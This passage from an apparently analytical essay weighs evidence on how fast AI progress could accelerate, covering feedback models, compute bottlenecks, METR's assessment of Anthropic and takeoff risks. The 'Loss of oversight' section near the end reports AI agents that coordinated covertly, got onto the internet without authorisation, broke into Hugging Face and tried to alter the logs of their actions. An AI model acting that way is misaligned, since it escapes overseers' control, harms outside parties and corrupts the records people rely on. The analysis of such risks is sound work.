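Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use these estimates to calculate how fast progress might accelerate. Their group includes researchers from several universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. They average the estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and set the first doubling time at 4.5 months, roughly the time training efficiency now takes to double. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, software improves ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at the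 present pace takes about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes late. In the first twelve months of this calculation, software doubles fewer than four times, compared with two or three times at today's pace. It doubles almost five more times in the next five months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that, with the same numbers, the equation reaches infinity at 19 months. So the tenfold speed-up arrives two months before the model breaks down, in the part of the curve where constraints the model omits are most likely to matter.

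The λ estimate of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas people in larger teams usually get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that their data still give the right ratio of λ to β. But the speed of the explosion depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If both exponents were half as large, r would be unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take 32 months instead of 17.

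The start of the explosion raises a similar problem. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run AI equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Taken literally, the equation with λ = 1.40 would turn a thousandfold increase in labour into an immediate 16,000-fold increase in speed. The 17-month calculation avoids this by starting from today's pace, but it may underestimate the speed of progress in the first months of automation.

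Jones's model has no limit on how much research people can do in parallel. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which the present level of software limits how much progress extra researchers can add. This equation is more realistic but harder to estimate from the available data. Economists built Jones's model for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year, so its success there is weak evidence that it would work for a workforce that multiplies a thousandfold.

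Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. Language models commonly use residual connections, a design feature inspired by computer vision research, but a count of language papers leaves out the effort that went into that research. If the omitted effort grew more slowly than the measured effort, the true r is higher than the estimate. For output, the researchers had only an average rate of software progress for each field and had to assume that it was constant.

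It is also unclear what S should measure. The equation fits best when better software means more AI researchers of the same ability, but an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would discover very little. The existing estimates of r instead use training efficiency, which produces a more capable AI from the same chips. Chan and colleagues have to assume that these gains in ability are worth a proportional number of extra researchers. This assumption understates the feedback if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, and overstates it if ability rises much more slowly than training efficiency.

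### Compute for experiments

Past progress came from more chips as well as more researchers, and the estimate of r depends heavily on how much of that progress is attributed to each. According to Ho and Whitfill's figures for 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while language-model software became roughly three times as efficient each year. If all of the efficiency gain is attributed to researchers, r is about 1.3.

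Ho and Whitfill instead give compute a weight of two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending, which puts r near 0.96. That value applies to a company whose staff and compute both grow. In a software-driven explosion, the supply of chips stays roughly fixed, so only labour's one-third weight counts, and the effective value of r falls to about 0.3. The same correction cuts the estimates based on papers from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6. On this assumption, all their estimates fall below 1, which is too low to sustain the explosion.

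This correction may not apply, because better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If S doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and, on the same chips, twice as many experiments of a given kind, so both inputs grow. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, noting that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

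Research labour can make up for scarce compute only if small experiments remain informative. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. In their simpler model the two are substitutes, so a laboratory short of chips could compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully. Their second model assumes that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest training runs. Under that assumption, labour and compute are estimated from the same data to be strong complements, meaning that more of one achieves little without more of the other.

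According to Chan and colleagues, a software-driven explosion isn't possible in the second case, where experiments must keep up with the size of frontier systems. An efficiency improvement lets an experiment of a given effective size use less compute, but it also increases the effective size of frontier systems by the same proportion. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can therefore never run more frontier-scale experiments than before.

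Nobody knows which of the two models is closer to the truth. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large systems from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. But some improvements show their value only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps large training runs much more than small ones.

Even when compute is a bottleneck, it might allow a large speed-up first. A standard formula for combining compute K and labour L with equal weights is

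F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other. At ρ = −0.2, as L becomes infinite the second term vanishes and F approaches 2^5 × K, or 32 times K. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the corresponding result for AI research: an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress about 30 times faster. At that pace a decade of software progress would take four months, although the pace would drop again as ideas became harder to find.

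Critics of the formula doubt that today's laboratories are the right baseline. In a world with the same chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal person, fitting the formula would also give a low ceiling on what extra labour could achieve, even from billions of superintelligences. The ceiling comes from assuming that the present mix of researchers and chips happens to be balanced.

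### Data, stubborn tasks and training runs

AI systems also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly replaced this text by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI can change a training program and measure whether it improved. Biology suits it less well, because the answers often come from slow and noisy experiments. A shortage of data could therefore leave AI much further ahead in AI research than in other fields.

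Tasks that AI can't do create a different bottleneck. If AI does 95% of research work instantly and people do the remaining 5% at their old pace, research becomes 20 times faster. Extra copies of the same AI wouldn't make it any faster, so progress can continue to accelerate only if AI takes over more of the remaining tasks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two effects. In its equations, one parameter sets the rate at which better technology raises the research AI can do with each unit of compute, and another sets the rate at which it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. This improves on models that count only copies, but it omits the compute needed for experiments and training. Chan and colleagues report a related theoretical result, that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion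 despite the tasks that are hard to automate. There are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow research.

Acceleration can sustain itself before AI research is fully automated. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much monthly software progress changes when existing software improves by 1%. The improvement affects later progress directly, usually by leaving harder problems, and indirectly, by providing more capable AI to work on them. Acceleration sustains itself if the two effects together raise monthly progress by more than 1%. Under full automation, the effects sum to 1 − β + λ, so the condition is equivalent to r > 1. The indirect effect is weaker under partial automation, and by their rough calibration the total is still below the threshold but rising.

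The acceleration may not last after the threshold is crossed, because the strength of each effect can change. AI might speed up its own development for a year until chips or data run short. The gains might also be narrow, if AI became much better at finding efficient algorithms but not comparably better at other economically valuable work.

Long training runs would slow the process even with ample data and chips. Frontier runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would slow an explosion. Developers can improve a finished model several times without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training reaches a given level of ability sooner, but how far these methods can go is unknown.

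### The time around the loop

The feedback equation treats progress as continuous, as if each tiny improvement in software immediately began producing the next, but real AI systems improve in steps. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the length of each step the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to contribute to the next one. It ranges from seconds for a change to the software around a model to decades for a new way of making chips.

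If each generation takes a fixed amount of time, software quality can't become infinite by any particular date, because only finitely many generations fit into the time available and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be very fast. If quality starts at 2 and each three-month generation squares it, it rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. This is faster than any exponential, because the percentage gain per generation keeps rising without limit.

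Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each generation takes shrinks quickly towards zero. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of making faster computers. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. If some part of the process can't take less than three months, the doubling time stops shrinking at three months. Computers then become 16 times faster every year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

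Ord shows that how much AI improves in each generation matters surprisingly little for whether its abilities would become infinite in finite time. Even a fixed gain per generation would be enough if generations shortened fast enough, and no gain would be enough otherwise. He considers it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. In a plausible explosion, growth would therefore accelerate while AI replaced human labour and shortened the generations, continue at a high but steady rate once they could get no shorter, and level off near some limit on AI's abilities.

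Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding a fixed delay to the feedback equation. If software improvements start to help research only after a delay, S no longer reaches infinity at 19 months or at any other finite time. When r is above 1, each delay period eventually raises S to roughly the power r. With r at 1.39, software 1,000 times better than at the start would be about 14,000 times better one period later and nearly 600,000 times better after another.

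Generation time therefore affects the speed of takeoff mainly through its minimum. A three-month minimum still allows a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, and possibly a short one. It makes a foom lasting hours or days much less likely, unless a few generations are enough or most of the improvement comes from loops that need no new training run. Ord doubts that such loops could provide most of the improvement, because an AI that only rewrites the software around itself would probably soon run out of useful changes.

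### Davidson's model and its successors

The *Takeoff speeds report* describes Davidson's 2023 model, which starts earlier than the feedback equation and includes growing investment. The model measures progress in effective compute, the computing power of the largest training run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means organisations could profitably use the AI for a task within a year if they made it a priority.

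The length of takeoff then depends on how fast effective compute grows. Covering the 10,000-fold gap would take 5.7 years if compute grew fivefold a year, a rate he thought it would probably exceed, and two years if it grew 100-fold a year, which he considered possible. He expected companies to buy more chips as the value of AI became obvious, and AI to do a growing share of the research. On a conservative guess, AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy would make AI research 1.3 times as fast. On a more aggressive guess, such AI would already have automated 40% of AI research and made it 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

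Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 10% chance that takeoff in this sense lasts under three months, 25% under a year, 50% under three years and 80% under ten. Counting only tasks in AI research, he gave about a 10% chance of under a year, 30% of under three years and 70% of under ten. He said these probabilities were still changing and not robust. He also thought the next stage, from AGI to superintelligence, would probably take less than a year unless people chose to slow it down.

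These figures are very sensitive to how hard AGI is to build. Davidson's median assumption was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^36 arithmetic operations. If the median were 10^31, he would give a 40% chance of a takeoff in under one year and a 70% chance of one in under three. Lower requirements both bring AGI closer and shorten the takeoff, which is a reason for short timelines and fast takeoff to go together. For any given requirement, however, a faster takeoff goes with later AGI, because earlier AI did less to speed up its arrival.

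Davidson also worked out what his model implied for world output. He expected output's doubling time to shrink by a factor of three or four a couple of times, and by slightly less than two after that. A fast takeoff by Christiano's test requires a factor of more than four, so Davidson's best guess was a slow takeoff, but close to the threshold.

Later models concentrate on AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, divides takeoff into milestones. An early one is the superhuman coder, AI that can do all of a laboratory's research engineering, and a later one is AI that can do all AI research. The group estimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, and how much AI would speed up the work. One researcher who finds the scenario aggressive but plausible estimates that people working without AI would need perhaps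 five years to get from the superhuman coder to AI that can do all AI research. That step would take a year if AI made research five times faster on average, or three months if it made research 20 times faster.

Forethought's model begins once AI can do all the research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give about a 60% chance that better software alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. A year of progress means the recent yearly gain from better software and more compute combined, so software alone would have to match both.

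These forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. Davidson's 2023 median of three years is the time for AI to go from 20% of tasks to all of them while investment is rising. The AI Futures method gives the time between research milestones. Davidson and Houlden estimate amounts of progress, so getting a date for superintelligence from their figures also requires a guess about how far away it is. They consider superintelligence more likely than not within a year of full automation if it would have taken three years at the old pace, but unlikely if it would have taken ten.

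### Which inputs have been measured

The starting pace of software progress has the simplest effect. If the first doubling takes twice as long, so does every later one. Chan and colleagues start from an estimated doubling time of 4.5 months. Cunningham and colleagues use another measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text, which better algorithms cut by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that pace, about one doubling every nine months, the tenfold speed-up would come after nearly three years instead of 17 months. The faster figure is probably more relevant to frontier systems. Despite the gap between the two figures, the starting pace is one of the better-measured inputs.

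Estimates of r come only from papers, staff numbers and spending. The evidence on experiments is weaker still, since Whitfill and Wu's data fit both the view that an explosion is possible and the view that it is not. Researchers know roughly how long frontier training runs take, but not the minimum time the whole loop takes. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report that minimum. Davidson's 10,000-fold gap is a judgement based on comparisons with human and animal brains and on how unevenly AI performs across tasks.

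Cunningham and colleagues most want AI companies to publish how fast their internal algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. With these numbers, forecasters would no longer have to guess how much chips and researchers each contribute to AI progress.

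Better data would still leave a wide range of dates. When Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random, the single forecast of 19 months becomes a distribution. As the end approaches, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the remaining wait. If r might be only barely above 1, the average wait becomes infinite because a few extremely slow cases dominate it, so the median is a safer summary of such forecasts.

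Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments than fit more equations to old data. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see who finds better algorithms, or test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The second test needs enough compute for a frontier training run, so very few organisations could run it.

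## What the record of technological progress and current AI measurements show

The history of technology gives a rough base rate for sudden jumps, and measurements of current AI can show whether progress is already speeding up.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. The researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions to find inventions that looked like sudden advances, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each invention, they chose a measure with enough historical data and compared every new data point with a straight line or exponential fitted to the earlier ones.

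They measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, a technology at 600 units has been gaining two units a year, and five years later it reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called a jump of at least 100 years large. They called it robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure remarkable.

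In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that 20 of the 38 trends had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 15 had a large one. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and these appeared in 12 of the trends (32%). Such jumps occurred about once per trend per thousand years on average, and contributed an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. Grace concluded that large jumps are more common than she had thought, but still not very common.

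The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. They also checked two AI trends and found no jump of ten years or more in either. The ratings of chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network known for its 2012 advance in image recognition, was only a few years ahead of its trend, although that trend covered just two earlier years.

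Some of the ten events resemble the mechanisms that Yudkowsky describes. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving steadily since 1903, but until then none could fly far enough to compete. The jump would have astonished anyone who tracked only Atlantic crossings, but it was foreseeable from the speed and range of aeroplanes.

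The size of a discontinuity also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The SS *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend through the earlier ships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that fits them better. An AI takeoff could likewise look like a discontinuity to a forecaster who extends an exponential trend, but look on trend to one who has assumed acceleration.

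Jumps were most common in product features that weren't the product's main purpose, such as the size of ships. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. This fits Christiano's argument that progress is smoother when many people are paying for it, but Grace didn't test whether effort was the reason. She also noticed that 15 trends had sharply changed speed at some point, and that in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace says someone should check whether this pattern holds. If it does, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

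The study is fairly good evidence against expecting a huge discontinuity by default, but much weaker evidence against a fast takeoff, because a fast takeoff doesn't require a discontinuity. Its scale is also too coarse for AI. If the efficiency of AI training triples every year, ten years of progress is a factor of about 59,000, and a laboratory could make two years' progress overnight without it counting as a discontinuity under the study's method.

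### Time horizons and the Capabilities Index

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Task length is the time skilled people take to do the task, and most of the tasks involve software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

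The January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 (17-fold growth a year), compared with about 196 days since 2019 (less than fourfold). METR later corrected its method, which cut some recent values by up to 20%, and other estimates made since then are nearer four months, or eightfold growth a year. Horizons therefore began growing faster around 2024. It is hard to tell whether they have sped up again, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

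On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, AI progress sped up in 2024 and has been roughly steady since. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A September 2026 update gives 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 16 points a year.

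Steady progress on the index still means rapid growth in effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that ten times as much effective compute adds about 15 points. By that estimate, scores would rise by a steady 15 points or so a year if effective compute grew tenfold every year.

### Automation is not acceleration

The laboratories' figures for automation have risen much more abruptly than either measure. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did by itself, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic's own models rated the work for the second figure, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about it.

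OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people also had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

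These are levels of automation, and a high level doesn't by itself make progress accelerate. Unless AI keeps taking over more of the work, it gives only a one-off speed-up, as in the earlier example of research that is 95% automated. The remaining problems also still get harder.

The figures Cunningham and colleagues use suggest that such a speed-up could wear off quickly. Research effort has roughly tripled every year, and so has the efficiency of AI algorithms. If that relationship holds, a single doubling of research productivity would eventually leave AI about seven and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and growth would return to its old rate. Acceleration can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI raises research productivity enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, without more staff or chips.

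Measures of individual productivity don't settle whether this is happening. Anthropic found that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, a METR (2026) review had made similar criticisms of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, including its small sample and the framing of its questions.

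### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the rate of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

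The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

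METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, though the early acceleration in late 2025 probably had other causes as well. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have sped progress up by a factor of about 1.7.

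That is closer to Anthropic's own position than the headlines suggest. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's published estimates of the overall speed-up had risen from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 in the weeks before METR's estimate of 1.9. The last increase came from including models that Anthropic hadn't released. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

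The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic redacted most of the information that METR had found most useful, so readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it hard to say by how much.

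The index also covers only tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier work may have sped up less. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

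Even if the doubling is real, it doesn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. Thezvi accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Those models cover only a short period, though, and one year of doubled progress is compatible with several futures. If there was a single jump, the next year should bring one year's progress at the old pace. If the pace has doubled for good, it should bring two years' worth at that old pace. Only three years' worth or more would suggest that the acceleration is sustaining itself.

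### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop from public data. By their estimate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. But the remaining problems are harder, and in the past each successive doubling of efficiency has required twice as much research effort. So the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points make AI research twice as productive, which is about 15% more productive for each point.

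The economists use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research productivity by only about half, so the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration. But they think it has been getting stronger, and Chan and colleagues likewise say that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

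The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the paper also cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold, which includes improvements made after a model's main training. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. A METR (2026) note by two of the same researchers calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

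Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, was more sceptical that same month. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.7 times on the economists' figures. He expects AI to progress extremely quickly compared with other technologies, but argues that it can still automate only short pieces of research, and that each further gain will take exponentially more compute and money. He also saw no sign that progress was speeding up.

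METR's report came out two months later and counts against that last point, at least for Anthropic. It weakens Naam's main argument less, since a loop can be strong enough to double the pace but too weak to keep raising it. Naam has some support from a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, which suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems in about three years.

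Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could be real but brief. AI is likely to help most with problems where it can easily check its answers, such as making code run faster on a given chip. If the code already runs at half its maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed. Progress would surge while AI worked through these problems, then slow once harder problems limited it. I find this the most natural way to reconcile METR's finding with Naam's scepticism, but nobody outside the laboratories can tell which kinds of improvement produced the recent gains.

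### The olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky and Christiano made one forecast that events have since tested. In late 2021 they estimated the chance that by 2025 an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The AI had to exist before that year's contest and work within its time limits. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano gave it no more than 8%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and set out rules for deciding which problem was hardest.

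In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under Christiano's rules. Yudkowsky's forecast on the medal was therefore better than Christiano's, although both had thought it unlikely.

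The result raises the odds of a fast takeoff by at most a factor of two, because Yudkowsky had considered it about twice as likely as Christiano had. Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff would rise to about one in two if their forecasts fully represented the fast and slow views. The forecasts don't represent those views very well, because someone who expects a slow takeoff could also have expected quick progress in mathematics, where AI can learn from checking its own answers. Progress to gold wasn't especially sudden either. DeepMind's systems had come within one point of it in 2024, though they took up to three days on some problems.

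The blogger Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, cites olympiad gold as one sign that people are losing their place as the most intelligent things. It may well be one, but forecasts of when AI will reach a certain level mostly test timelines. They provide little evidence about how long AI will take to go from human level to superintelligence.

### World output so far

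By Christiano's output test, no takeoff has begun. World output has been growing at about 3% a year, which adds roughly 13% over four years, while a slow takeoff requires output to double in that time.

Cunningham and colleagues report that AI's measured contribution to output remains small compared with its abilities. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years, or less than 0.3% a year. For output to double in four years, annual growth would have to rise by 16 percentage points, from 3% to 19%.

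In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in part of 2026. The growth rate rose without either main company needing to speed up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

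If growth like this continued until AI dominated the economy, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. In the toy economy described earlier, the takeoff was slow when AI output tripled each year and fast when it quadrupled. Revenue is only a rough guide to AI output, and it can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips unless companies earn more and more from each chip. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the chip supply grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is between the slow and fast cases.

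### Observations that would separate the views

Most of what has happened so far is consistent with both a fast and a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky and Christiano both allowed for smooth trends in benchmarks, and almost any intelligence explosion would include an early stage in which AI writes most of a laboratory's code. AI's small effect on world output is consistent with a fast takeoff that happens without years of rapid growth beforehand, a slow takeoff in which those years have not yet begun, or no takeoff at all.

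The large investment and revenue support Christiano's view more than Yudkowsky's, because Christiano predicted them more clearly. His view would gain strong support if growth in world output also rose to 10% and then 20% a year while AI still needed people for much of its work. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if AI came to do nearly all AI research while regulation and slow adoption kept growth near 3%. That would leave little time for the gradual economic change that Christiano expected to come first, though it would not prove that the last stage will be sudden.

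The pace of progress inside the laboratories would be more useful for judging whether an intelligence explosion has started. Two tests are whether the pace rises again in 2027 by more than extra staff and chips can explain, and whether the gains reach work that is hard to grade. Anthropic has promised an analysis of its pace. Comparable figures from OpenAI and Google would show whether the gap between METR's figures of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers reflects a real lead. Naam would have to revise his estimate substantially if the pace kept rising at several companies whose research budgets had stopped growing.

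## Whether a faster takeoff would make catastrophe more likely

Nobody has lived through an AI takeoff, so the evidence on whether a fast one would be more dangerous than a slow one consists of arguments about what could go wrong and how much extra time would help. Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could raise the risk: AI's abilities could grow faster than society can adapt, people could lose oversight of the systems, and the checks that stop anyone from seizing power could fail.

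### Less time to find and fix faults

Suppose a laboratory needs three months to notice that its model deceives users, find the cause and correct it. If AI progress is ten times as fast as today, the best AI advances in those three months by what would now take two and a half years, and the correction may not work on the models the laboratory has built since. Passing a law usually takes much longer than three months, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance, including ways to verify any agreement to slow down.

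But AI can speed up the remedies too. In computer security, the same AI might find a flaw and write the patch, so defence could keep pace with attack. Defence is harder in biology because, even if AI sped up the design of both viruses and vaccines, people would still have to manufacture the vaccines and give them to one patient at a time, while a virus spreads by itself. Faster AI is therefore most dangerous where the remedy depends on slow physical or political work.

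It is unclear which of these cases alignment research resembles. If AI also made this research ten times faster, the laboratory would correct its model in nine days and lose nothing. But if people still had to do a fifth of the work at their old pace, alignment research could go at most five times as fast. Each advance in AI's abilities would then come with at most half as much alignment research as today. Something like this is plausible, because a laboratory can easily measure whether a change made training cheaper, but not whether it made a model honest.

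Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, doubt that AI can do this work safely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI able to discover useful alignment methods by itself would already be too intelligent and dangerous to trust. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) finds it hard to rule out a useful middle stage, in which AI has good ideas about alignment and still reliably avoids killing anyone. A longer takeoff would probably give researchers more time to work with such systems, if they exist.

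### Loss of oversight

As AI takes over AI research, people get fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to understand them. Nobody yet knows how to reliably use AI to oversee other AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a system with bad aims could corrupt the development of its successors or escape the environment meant to contain it.

They give an example from July 2026. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on computer-security tests, supposedly isolated from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

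Automation is the main cause of this danger, which would exist in a slow takeoff too. A company that hands its research to AI over ten years can lose its human experts as completely as one that does so in a year. But a faster takeoff puts companies that keep people involved at a greater disadvantage. If a model takes eleven months to develop and people take one month to review it, a rival that skips the review saves a twelfth of the time. If AI cuts development to one month and the review still takes a month, the rival saves half.

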